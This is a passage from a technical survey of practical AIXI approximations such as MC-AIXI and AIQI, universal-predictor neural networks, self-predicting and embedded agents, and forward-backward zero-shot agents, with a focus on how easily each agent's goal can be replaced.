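These tasks came from earlier research, so results on them are weak evidence of how MC-AIXI would do in environments that nobody picked. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a broader test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It approximates Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI maximises this score, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

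The AIQ test generates random programs in BF, a very simple programming language, and uses each one as an environment. It discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle and averages the agent's reward over the rest. Short programs come up more often, so they get more weight in the average.

Legg and Veness ran every program twice, reversing the sign of all rewards the second time. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both runs, so it averages zero. The score therefore measures how well an agent adapts to whichever of two opposite goals it is given, which is close to what the argument from AIXI requires.

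In runs of 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored higher than four simpler learning agents. It did worse relative to them in shorter runs because its model of the world takes longer to learn, and Legg and Veness couldn't find settings that fixed this. In runs of 50,000 cycles, more simulations consistently raised its score. Increasing $D$ seemed to stop helping at about 8 bits, though the margin of error was too large to be sure. Longer contexts may only help in longer runs. Many of the environments were also very simple, since almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, though a significant share had 20 or more.

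### Asking questions about the whole history

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, removed the restriction to the last $D$ bits. Their agent's trees branch on the answers to yes-or-no questions, which can be about anything in the history, such as whether infections have risen recently. The designers supply a large set of questions, and a selection procedure keeps the ones that best predict the reward.

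On four simple tasks the agent did at least as well as two other methods. Yang-Zhao and colleagues then had it control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, with contacts based on a real email network. The agent had 1,489 questions to choose from. In each cycle it could vaccinate a fifth of the people, quarantine anywhere from a fifth to all of them, or do nothing. It lost points for each positive test, vaccination and quarantine, and got a bonus for ending the epidemic.

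The agent learned sensible strategies. With a weak vaccine, it relied almost entirely on quarantine and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger one, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments. But it kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses did nothing. None of the questions gave it enough information about earlier vaccinations to notice this. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues selected the questions with a standard method instead of their own, the agent didn't improve with experience.

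One can also add questions later. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) presents an agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, that receives new knowledge from a person or another source while it runs and uses it to build new models of the environment. Its value is guaranteed to approach that of the best sequence of models available to it. It also controlled simulated epidemics and adapted quickly to useful new knowledge.

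### AIQI, an agent without a model of the world

All these agents predict what they will observe. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, or "Universal AI with Q-Induction", which predicts only how much reward it will get. AIQI learns directly from its history to predict the Q-value of each action, which is the expected future reward after taking that action. Without simulating the environment or planning, it then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

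The quantity it predicts is the return, a weighted sum of the rewards in the next $H$ cycles:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}\big),$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. AIQI rounds each return down to one of $M$ levels.

The agent learns from past returns, but the return for the previous action depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet. AIQI therefore uses $N$ predictors that take turns, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. If both are 4, the predictor for cycle 12 also handles cycles 4 and 8. The return for cycle 8 depends on the rewards in cycles 8 to 11, so the agent knows it by cycle 12.

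Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, suitable settings eventually bring AIQI's value within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1 (on a scale where the maximum value is 1), AIQI can meet this standard by acting randomly in one cycle out of 1,000, distinguishing 1,000 levels of return, looking 66 cycles ahead and using 104 predictors. AIXI doesn't meet the standard for any ε below 1/4, because it never acts at random and may stop exploring too early. But the standard compares an agent only with the best it can still do from its current position, so an agent can meet it even after making an irreversible mistake.

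The proof requires a grain of truth, which means that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct probabilities of its returns. This condition is hard to satisfy because those probabilities depend on what AIQI will do, and therefore on its own predictions. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The same proof also covers several interacting AIQI agents. Eventually, none of them can gain more than ε by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

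AIQI is weaker than AIXI in one respect, because only AIXI can learn a good strategy by watching a bad one. Suppose a task takes several steps and gives the agent a reward of 1 if it completes them all, 0 if it starts and gives up, and 0.2 if it never starts. Another agent has been in control so far and has completed one in ten of the tasks it started. AIQI learns from this record that starting gives an average reward of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for not starting, so it doesn't start. AIXI would learn from the same record that completing every step gives a reward of 1, and would complete them.

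Kim and Lee compared a computable version, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI, which also uses context trees. They ran both agents on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight random seeds each. In all three, AIQI-CTW collected more reward in the same amount of real time. It decides much faster because it doesn't run simulations.

MC-AIXI had far fewer resources here than in the tests by Veness and colleagues. In rock-paper-scissors it ran 200 simulations per action instead of the 5,000 it had needed to play almost perfectly. In Kuhn poker it stopped after 10,000 cycles instead of five million. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. So AIQI-CTW is the better choice when computation is limited, but we can't tell from this comparison which agent would do better with much more. The theorem doesn't apply to these runs, because it requires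 $N$ to be larger than $H$ and here they were equal.

### Twelve characters of memory

These tasks are tiny compared with what other AI systems do in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. The largest $D$ that Veness and colleagues used was 96 bits, or 12 characters of text. They thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Systems that can cope with them use neural networks instead of context trees, and Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's theory is arguably not the main force behind modern AI.

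MC-AIXI still matters to Armstrong's argument because it is a computable variant that people have run, and it plays almost as well as possible on small tasks. How much this helps the argument depends on how many goals it covers.

### A goal that depends on an old observation

MC-AIXI's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards, which are numbers encoded in some of the bits of each percept. As with AIXI, one changes the goal by changing whatever sends the rewards. Unlike in AIXItl, negative rewards cause no problems, because the program adds a constant to make all rewards non-negative. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead.

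One could also leave the percepts unchanged and have ρUCT sum a utility function over the simulated futures. The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) covers knowledge-seeking agents, relatives of AIXI with a utility function that values information instead of reward.

As with AIXItl, the environment calculates the reward, but MC-AIXI has to predict it from the last $D$ bits. To see what this excludes, suppose an agent sees a red or green lamp and then walks down a corridor. At the end it gets a reward of 1 for going left if the lamp was red, or right if it was green. Actions, observations and rewards take one bit each, and $D$ is 32, as in the 1d maze.

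When the agent predicts the result of going left, that action is bit 1 of its history, counting back from the most recent. The reward and the observation from one cycle earlier are bits 2 and 3, so the observation from $j$ cycles earlier is bit $3j$. If the agent saw the lamp ten cycles ago, its colour is bit 30 and the agent can learn the rule. If it saw the lamp eleven cycles ago, the colour is bit 33, and no tree uses it. Going left has then been rewarded about half the time in contexts that look the same. After 500 rewards in 1,000 attempts, the KT estimate is 500.5/1,001, which is exactly 1/2, and the estimate for going right is about the same. The agent has to guess, however long it practises. It could in principle record the colour in its own actions, by always pressing left in the corridor after a red lamp, but nothing leads its planner to start doing this.

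Increasing $D$ to 33 lets the agent learn the goal, but not easily. A suffix tree can reach bit 33 only by branching on the bits before it, including the ten actions in the corridor. If the agent acts randomly there, those actions form 1,024 patterns, and the agent has to learn what the lamp means separately for each one. The trees of Yang-Zhao and colleagues would need only a single question, such as "Was the lamp red?", but someone has to think of including that question.

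The reward also has to arrive within the horizon. With $m = 4$, MC-AIXI will take 1 point now over 100 points in ten cycles, because it adds up only the rewards of the next four. In Pac-Man, clearing the maze earns 100 points, but the agent can't plan for that bonus until it is four moves from the last piece of food, and even then it can't tell from its observations that no other food remains. It goes after food because each piece is worth 10 points. A longer horizon helps only if the agent also runs enough simulations to compare the additional futures. AIQI has a similar limit, since it predicts only the rewards of the next $H$ cycles.

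So MC-AIXI accepts any reward signal, as Armstrong's argument requires, but it is competent only when the signal is predictable from recent bits and the rewards come soon. One could increase $D$ and $m$ for a particular goal, but the agent would then need more experience and more computation.

Replacing the goal takes some relearning. Because each percept bit has its own tree, one can delete the trees for the reward bits and keep those for the observations. The observation trees may lose some accuracy, since past rewards are part of their contexts. Keeping the old reward trees would be worse than deleting them. If an action has earned a one-bit reward 1,000 times in some context and the new goal never rewards it, the KT estimate for that context falls to 1/2 only after 1,000 unrewarded tries. The agent of Yang-Zhao and colleagues also needs to select its questions again, because it kept the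 ones that predicted the old reward. AIQI has no observation trees to keep, so it has to relearn everything.

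## Neural networks trained as universal predictors

MC-AIXI starts every task with empty context trees and learns only during the task. A neural network can instead do most of the computation once, in training, and then predict quickly. If its training data come from enough different programs, its predictions approach those of the universal prior. But such a network only predicts, so any goal has to be supplied separately.

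### Paying for prediction once

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads, and half from a fair coin. The network reads the flips so far and outputs a probability for the next one. Training adjusts the network to reduce its log-loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual next flip. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9.

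Of all these sequences, 9/16 begin with three heads and 17/32 begin with four. After three heads, the next flip is therefore heads 17/18 of the time, and the network gets the lowest average loss by predicting that probability. It thus learns to make the same prediction as Bayes's rule, although nobody programmed the rule in. Under Bayes's rule, three heads make the always-heads coin eight times as likely as the fair one, so the probability of another head is $\tfrac89 + \tfrac19\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{17}{18}$.

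The same holds for any collection of sources $\nu$. The predictor with the lowest log-loss is the Bayesian mixture

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\;\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $w_\nu(x_{<t})$ is the probability of source $\nu$ given the sequence so far. The network's parameters don't change after training. It adapts to a new sequence through its internal activations as it reads.

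To approximate the universal prior, one replaces the coins with random programs. Nobody can calculate the universal prior, but it is easy to draw samples from it by running such programs and recording their output. Some programs run forever, so in practice one sets limits of $L$ bits, $s$ steps and $n$ output symbols. The samples then come from

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\;\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

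where $U^s(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$ within $s$ steps. As the limits grow, this approaches the universal prior.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran the first large test of this idea. They generated programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of the BF language that the AIQ test uses. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers favoured more promising ones, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that the mixture stays universal despite this bias under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps some chance of being generated.

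Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for random programs, they also trained networks on two easier kinds of data: sequences from variable-length Markov models, for which CTW gives the best possible predictions, and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

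On the Markov data, the largest transformers and LSTMs predicted about as well as CTW, and the transformer's predictions nearly matched CTW's even on a single sequence. On the algorithmic tasks, the largest transformer clearly did best. On the random programs, larger networks did better, and all of them had a lower loss than a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. The researchers had calculated that bound from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw.

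Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov data.

The clearest failure came with longer sequences. The networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and on sequences of 1,024 the transformers failed while the LSTMs got only somewhat worse. CTW works at any length. The Bayesian argument covers only data like the training data, so even if a network matches CTW perfectly on such data, the argument doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other data. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore don't claim that their networks are universal.

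### From random programs to internet text

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large language models. Internet text comes from many processes, including people proving theorems, writing software and reporting chess games. To predict a passage well, a network has to work out which process produced it and continue that process. A good predictor can also compress text, because it can store likely symbols in very few bits. Genewein and colleagues therefore view pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

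Compression can also test the idea on data unlike the training text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Without further training, Chinchilla compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. The specialised formats compressed them less, with PNG reducing the images to 61.7% and FLAC reducing the audio to 30.3%.

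These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the one gigabyte of data it compressed. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that even small transformers can do well on several types of data but generally transfer poorly to types they haven't trained on. So the broad transfer that the argument needs may appear only in much larger models, or only with more varied data, though nobody yet knows at what point.

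Large language models also aren't exact Bayesian predictors. The same review mentions a study in which Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically violate a condition that any Bayesian predictor satisfies when the order of the data doesn't matter.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues write that "deriving practical algorithms that scale remains elusive" for the AIXI framework, and they call their arguments for the current approach neither complete nor conclusive. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a trained model is fairly compared only with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Such an AIXI would keep learning for as long as it runs, whereas today's models are still weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

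### Errors that the average hides

A real network only comes close to the lowest possible log-loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this matters. Let $\eta$ be the network's average excess loss over a whole sequence, in bits, and let $w_\mu$ be the share of training sequences that come from source $\mu$. They proved that the network's total squared prediction error on $\mu$ is at most about

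$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The exact mixture has only the first term. Under the universal prior, $1/w_\mu$ is roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source. The second term can therefore double with each extra bit in that program.

Their proof that this can happen uses a string that starts only one training sequence in $2^{20}$, or about a million. Suppose that a network predicts perfectly except after this string, where it gives 50/50 predictions for the next 10,485 bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and only in one sequence out of about a million, so the average excess loss is at most 0.01 bits. A source that always starts with this string and then prints only zeros is easy to predict, yet the network does no better than guessing for 10,485 bits in a row.

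The extra squared error in this example is below 0.01 when averaged over all sources in their training proportions. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still be useless in some rare environment. Li and Teng also show that the possible damage shrinks if the important tasks are not much rarer in training than in use, which supports adding synthetic data about rare but important tasks.

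### How learning shortens Levin search

Prediction can also speed up problem solving. Levin search may take $2^{\ell}$ times as long as the best program for the task. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, take up a suggestion that Solomonoff made in the 1980s, which is to learn from experience which programs to try first. If a trained model gives program $A$ the probability $m(A \mid x)$ after reading task $x$, a search guided by the model needs a time of at most

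$$C_A\cdot\frac{1}{m(A\mid x)}\cdot T_A(x),$$

where $T_A(x)$ is the time that $A$ itself needs and $C_A$ is the overhead of running $A$ inside the solver. Without learning, $m$ is $2^{-\ell(A)}$, which gives back Levin's factor. In the earlier table, a 40-bit program that runs for a microsecond could take 13 days to find. If training has raised its probability to one in a thousand, the search takes about a millisecond, apart from the overhead.

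A language model that reasons step by step doesn't choose a program and then run it, so Achille and Soatto extend the bound to chains of reasoning. They measure the time a chain requires as its length divided by its probability, so a chain of 1,000 steps that the model produces one time in 50 counts as 50,000 steps. Sampling chains until one succeeds can take far longer, because a few attempts may run extremely long, so the solver has to divide its time among several attempts, as Levin search does.

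They also show that the largest possible speed-up is $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. If the data shorten the solution's description from 40 bits to 10, the search becomes up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times faster. The speed-up can't exceed $2^{K(q)}$, where $K(q)$ is the length of the shortest program for the process that generated the data.

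Achille and Soatto note that there is therefore nothing to learn from the output of random programs drawn from the universal prior, since Levin search already uses those weights. The small gains that Grau-Moya and colleagues found don't contradict this, because they compared their networks with random guessing and not with an ideal universal search. Achille and Soatto's argument suggests that human text is more useful because it comes from a much more complicated source.

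The theory assumes that the solver can check its answers and undo its attempts, as when it writes code and runs tests. The goal is then the checker, and one can replace it as easily as in plain Levin search. The speed-up, however, depends on the goal. Suppose two goals each have a 40-bit solution that runs for a microsecond. If one solution resembles the training data and the other shares nothing with it, the first may take a millisecond to find and the second 13 days. The second could take even longer if training has lowered its probability.

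### When the agent's actions change the data

So far the network has only had to predict data that its predictions don't affect. An agent uses the network's predictions to choose its actions, and those actions influence what it observes next. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows with small examples how this can go wrong.

In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and another action gives the same reward with probability 9/10. The training data come from an agent that always chose the safe action. A network can predict these data perfectly and still assign the other action only a 1/10 chance of reward, because the data never show that action's results. An agent that plans with this network always plays safe, so it never discovers the error and gets 0.4 less reward per round, on average, than it would from the better action.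 An agent with the opposite goal, minimizing reward, would try the other action and at least see the mistake.

In another example, the agent chooses between two actions several times and then gets either a reward or nothing. With 20 choices there are about a million sequences. All but one lead to a reward with probability 1/2. The exception does so with probability 1/4, but the network predicts 3/4. If the training data come from random choices, this sequence occurs about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A planner that compares all the sequences will choose this one, because it has the highest predicted probability of reward. In general, searching for the highest predicted reward also finds places where the prediction is too high.

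Suwandi measures the problem with a number $\kappa$, which is the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any situation more common than it was in training. In the last example, $\kappa$ is $2^{20}$. For infinitely many computable environments, the extra prediction error can be of the order of

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)},$$

so a rare environment and a rare course of action can multiply each other's effect. They don't always do so. If the agent's observations haven't yet given any clue about which environment it is in, only $\kappa$ matters.

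However, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both the chosen policy and the best one have a coverage factor of at most $\kappa$, the agent loses at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot\kappa\,\eta}$ compared with planning on the exact mixture. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this is about 0.12. These are worst-case bounds, and Suwandi stresses that they don't describe how any particular trained network behaves.

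A network trained on recorded behaviour can lead an agent to choose badly even when the records cover every action. Suppose doctors give a strong drug only to patients with bad test results, and the records omit those results. A network trained on the records will correctly predict that patients who get the drug often do badly. An agent that uses this prediction to choose treatments may withhold a drug that works.

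The choice of goal therefore matters even though the predictor itself has no goal. The value of $\kappa$ depends on the agent's actions, which change with its goal. For example, a network trained on a delivery robot's records may predict streets and doorways very well. If the robot's goal is changed to repairing roofs, the same network has to predict events that hardly occurred in its training data.

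### Adding a goal to a predictor

A trained predictor has no goal parameter. Log-loss is the training objective, and the finished network only outputs probabilities. There are three common ways to add a goal, and they differ in what replacing the goal requires.

MC-AIXI could plan with a neural network instead of CTW, using the network to generate simulated percepts and adding up a reward or any utility function over the simulated futures. *From AGI to ASI* suggests adding this kind of explicit planning on top of an increasingly universal predictor. The goal is then contained in the function and can be changed by editing it. The network's knowledge of the world remains useful, though it may need new data about situations that only the new goal leads to. As with AIXI, success also has to be identifiable from the percepts.

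Prompting takes even less computation. Under the Bayesian view, a prompt is evidence about which source the network is reading, so a prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails will make it predict further flips as if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If a task occurred in the training data, some prompt will make an ideal predictor settle on it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* also describes two cases where prompting fails. No prompt can select a task that had no probability in the training data, and usually no prompt can select a mixture of two tasks, because more evidence tends to favour one of them. So a prompt can select the behaviour of a chess player or a tax adviser, but it may not be able to produce an agent with a goal unlike anything in the training data.

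Further training can teach the network to choose actions directly, for example by rewarding it for success. The goal then affects many parameters at once, so there may be no single place to edit it. For example, Ruoss and colleagues had the chess program Stockfish rate about 530 million positions from 10 million games, and trained a network to predict the ratings. The network plays strongly without searching ahead. If somebody wanted it to play losing chess, in which the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins, the ratings would be for the wrong game. They would have to rate the positions again and retrain the network. At best, they could keep only general features, such as which pieces attack each other. AIQI has the same problem when its goal changes.

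### Agents that predict themselves

Even with explicit planning, a goal can become part of what the predictor learns if the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that does this to shift most of the work from planning to prediction. AIXI searches for the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI predicts from experience what it will do. It estimates how much reward each possible action would bring if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

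Suppose that such an agent has earned its reward by making tea on each of the last thousand days. Once a day it can walk to the kitchen, which loses it 0.1 points, and make either tea or coffee. Its owner now changes the goal, so that coffee earns 1 point and tea earns nothing. The agent's knowledge of the kitchen is still correct, but it predicts from its record that, once there, it will make tea with 99% probability. The estimated value of going is $0.01\cdot 1 - 0.1 = -0.09$, so it stays where it is. If someone carried it to the kitchen, it would compare the two drinks directly and make coffee. Since it doesn't go, it gets no evidence that its prediction is out of date. It can avoid this if it explores, or if its hypotheses about itself allow for the change of goal. AIXI with the new utility function would go to the kitchen on the first day.

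*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction further. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, and it can't be one of its own hypotheses because it isn't computable. The paper's embedded agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, its surroundings and possibly other agents like it. A reflective oracle, the hypothetical device also used in the theory of AIQI, ensures that the true universe is among these hypotheses. These agents are therefore ideals too, but Meulemans and colleagues consider them a useful model of current AI agents, which likewise predict both actions and observations, using one network.

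An embedded agent treats its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An ordinary agent defects, but an embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it predicts a better result if it cooperates. The universal prior favors this reasoning because a universe in which two agents share a program has a shorter description than one in which each has its own.

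If someone changes the goal of only one of the two copies, that agent's beliefs about the other may also become wrong. It has learned to treat its own choices as evidence of what the other will do, but the two now choose for different reasons. It might cooperate because it expects the other to, or defect and wrongly expect the other to defect. Changing AIXI's utility function leaves its beliefs unchanged and as accurate as before. An embedded agent's utility function is just as easy to edit, but the agent then has to relearn how it behaves and whatever it had inferred from that about others.

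## Agents trained to accept many goals

Researchers can train an agent on many goals and give it the current goal as an input, alongside its observations. Such agents come closer than other working systems to having a goal parameter, because users can change the goal without retraining them. However, they perform better on some goals than on others, and the difference can be large even between two goals that look alike.

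### From target places to arbitrary rewards

An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state of its environment. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues trained neural networks called universal value function approximators, which take a goal as a second input and estimate the value of the state for that goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes a state and a goal and returns an action. The goal is usually a state to reach, such as a position for a robot's hand. If the hand ends up at a different position, the training algorithm can treat the attempt as a success at reaching that position.

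These agents accept only the kind of goal they were trained on. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that an agent trained to reach any target can't be told afterwards to go to the nearer of two targets, or to avoid certain places on the way. Another method, successor features, accepts any weighted sum of features that the designers list in advance, but every place that might become a target needs its own feature.

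Touati and Ollivier wanted an agent that first explores without any reward and can then follow any reward function it is given. Their method is forward-backward (FB) representations.

### How FB turns a reward into a policy

FB relies on the fact that an agent's value for any reward depends only on where the agent will go. For a policy $\pi$, let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of later visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, where a visit further in the future counts for less. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of the action is

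$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

Suppose that after turning left, an agent can expect three visits to the kitchen and one to the garden. If the kitchen gives a reward of 2 and the garden −1, turning left is worth $3\cdot 2-1=5$. If the rewards change, the agent can calculate the new value from the same visit counts.

This evaluates a fixed policy, but the best policy also changes with the reward. FB therefore learns a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. It trains two neural networks, $F$ and $B$, that output vectors of the same length, so that

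$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in which the agent was in $s'$. Each policy takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Training requires only recordings of an agent moving around. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm generates a random vector $z$ and picks a state $s^+$ from the recordings. It then adjusts the networks so that the number of visits to $s^+$ they predict from $s$ matches the number they predict from $s'$, plus one if $s'$ is $s^+$. The random vectors serve as practice goals, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free".

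When someone supplies a reward function, the agent converts it into a vector by averaging over the recorded states:

$$z_r=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s').$$

Substituting the approximation of $M$ into the formula for $Q$ gives $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is the score that $\pi_{z_r}$ uses to choose its actions. So if the networks are accurate, the agent always takes the best action assuming it follows the same policy afterwards, which makes the policy optimal.

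The goal parameter is $z$. One can send an agent to one place while keeping it away from another by setting $z$ to the first place's $B$ vector minus a multiple of the second's. Touati and Ollivier did this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, and the agents reached their targets without further training. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of $z$, so FB can represent the opposite of a goal as accurately as the goal itself.

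### 1,000 states and 100 numbers

In a world with 1,000 states, a reward function is a list of 1,000 numbers. If $d = 100$, the agent reduces this list to 100 numbers. The reduction is linear, so the reward functions it maps to $z=0$ form a space of at least 900 dimensions. Adding any of them to a goal doesn't change what the agent does.

To see what this can exclude, imagine a corridor of 1,000 cells, divided into 100 blocks of ten. Suppose each number in $B$ records whether a cell belongs to a particular block, and the agent spent equal time in every cell during training. Then $z$ contains only the average reward of each block, multiplied by a constant. Three goals turn out very differently:

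- Staying in the left half of the corridor gives a reward of 1 in exactly 50 blocks, so nothing is lost.
- Staying in cell 437 gives the same $z$ as a reward of 0.1 in each of the cells 431 to 440. The agent goes to the right block but has no reason to prefer cell 437 to its neighbours.
- A reward of 1 in every odd cell and −1 in every even cell averages to zero in each block. Every action gets a score of zero, so the agent can't tell which ones are better.

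The last goal is easy to describe and achieve, since the agent only has to step onto an odd cell and stay there. Even a simple goal can therefore be out of reach for an FB agent.

Any choice of 100 features would lose some goals, though which ones depends on the features. Any 101 states can have rewards, not all zero, that give $z=0$, because 101 vectors of 100 numbers can't be linearly independent. If someone drew each cell's reward at random, with an average of zero, the 100 features would on average capture only a tenth of the reward's variation. The reward the agent pursued would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the intended one.

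But people rarely choose random goals, and the features that FB learns tend to capture broad regions first. Touati and Ollivier found that with $d=25$, an agent in a maze often stopped right next to its target, and that its estimates were much sharper with $d=75$. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in Ms. Pacman, although the game has an enormous number of possible screens.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that if rewards may depend on both states and actions, an exact representation requires $d$ to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. With four actions, the 1,000 states require at least 4,000 numbers. If $d$ is smaller, the error in the estimated value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For the odd-and-even goal, the agent estimates a value of zero whether the reward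 in the cells is 1 or a million, so the error grows with the reward.

Training can also fail to find the best representation that fits in $d$ numbers, because the visits that $F$ has to predict depend on the policies, and the policies depend on $F$. Zheng and colleagues trained FB for 100,000 updates in a world with only three states and three actions, and FB still had clear errors. They also tried a simpler version that predicts the visits of whichever policy collected the data and improves on that policy once. This version raised the average score of a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645, but lowered a two-legged walker's score from 400 to 379.

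### The same agent with different rewards

Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models, and their performance on a new reward without further training "zero-shot". Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, report scores for single tasks, including four in which a simulated point has to reach and stay in one corner of a square. The highest possible score is about 1,000. The table compares FB with three methods that learn their features differently:

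| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 823 | 828 | 827 | 131 |
| TD-JEPA | 615 | 498 | 573 | 192 |
| HILP | 961 | 145 | 687 | 2 |
| ICVF | 919 | 87 | 486 | 402 |

FB does well in three corners and badly in the bottom right. That corner may be harder to reach or rarer in the training data, since three of the four methods scored lowest there. But this doesn't explain why FB scored 828 in the top right corner and ICVF only 87, so the choice of features also affects which goals an agent is good at, even when the goals differ only in location.

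The gap can also come from the way the goal is entered. One common method, least squares, chooses the $z$ whose reconstructed rewards are closest to the real ones on average. If only a few states have a high reward, the many others dominate the average, and the best states may not stand out. Tu and colleagues therefore adjust $z$ to separate high-reward states from the rest. They tested this on five trained humanoid agents with 45 reward functions each, changing only $z$. The agents averaged 50% of an expert's score with least squares and 70% with the best version of the new method. The adjustment took less than two seconds per task. It didn't help with the bottom right corner, where FB's score fell from 131 to 105.

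An agent that accepts arbitrary rewards isn't necessarily worse at simple goals. On a benchmark of navigation and object handling, Tu and colleagues compared zero-shot agents with goal-conditioned agents based on the same kind of features. The goal-conditioned agents succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. The zero-shot agents succeeded in 31.1% with least squares and 39.1% with the adjusted $z$, though they did worse on some of the tasks with objects.

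Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) introduced the humanoid agents in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Plain FB can collapse to a few policies when $d$ is limited and the data cover too little, so they also trained their agent to move like the people in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. On the 45 rewards, it reached on average 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each reward with a standard algorithm. A version with about eleven times as many parameters reached 72%. Converting a new reward into $z$ took about ten seconds, so the main drawback of changing this agent's goal this way is a lower score.

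The recordings also affect how the agent pursues a goal. When Tirinzoni and colleagues showed clips to 50 people, the viewers judged the agent more human-like than the specialised agents in 83% of cases and less human-like in 4%, with similar success at the reward-based tasks. But the agent had trouble with movements on the ground, which are very unlike most of the recordings. Its tendency to move like the people in the recordings may suit a designer who asks for forward movement, but not one who wants it to crawl. Changing $z$ doesn't remove this tendency, because training put it into all the policies.

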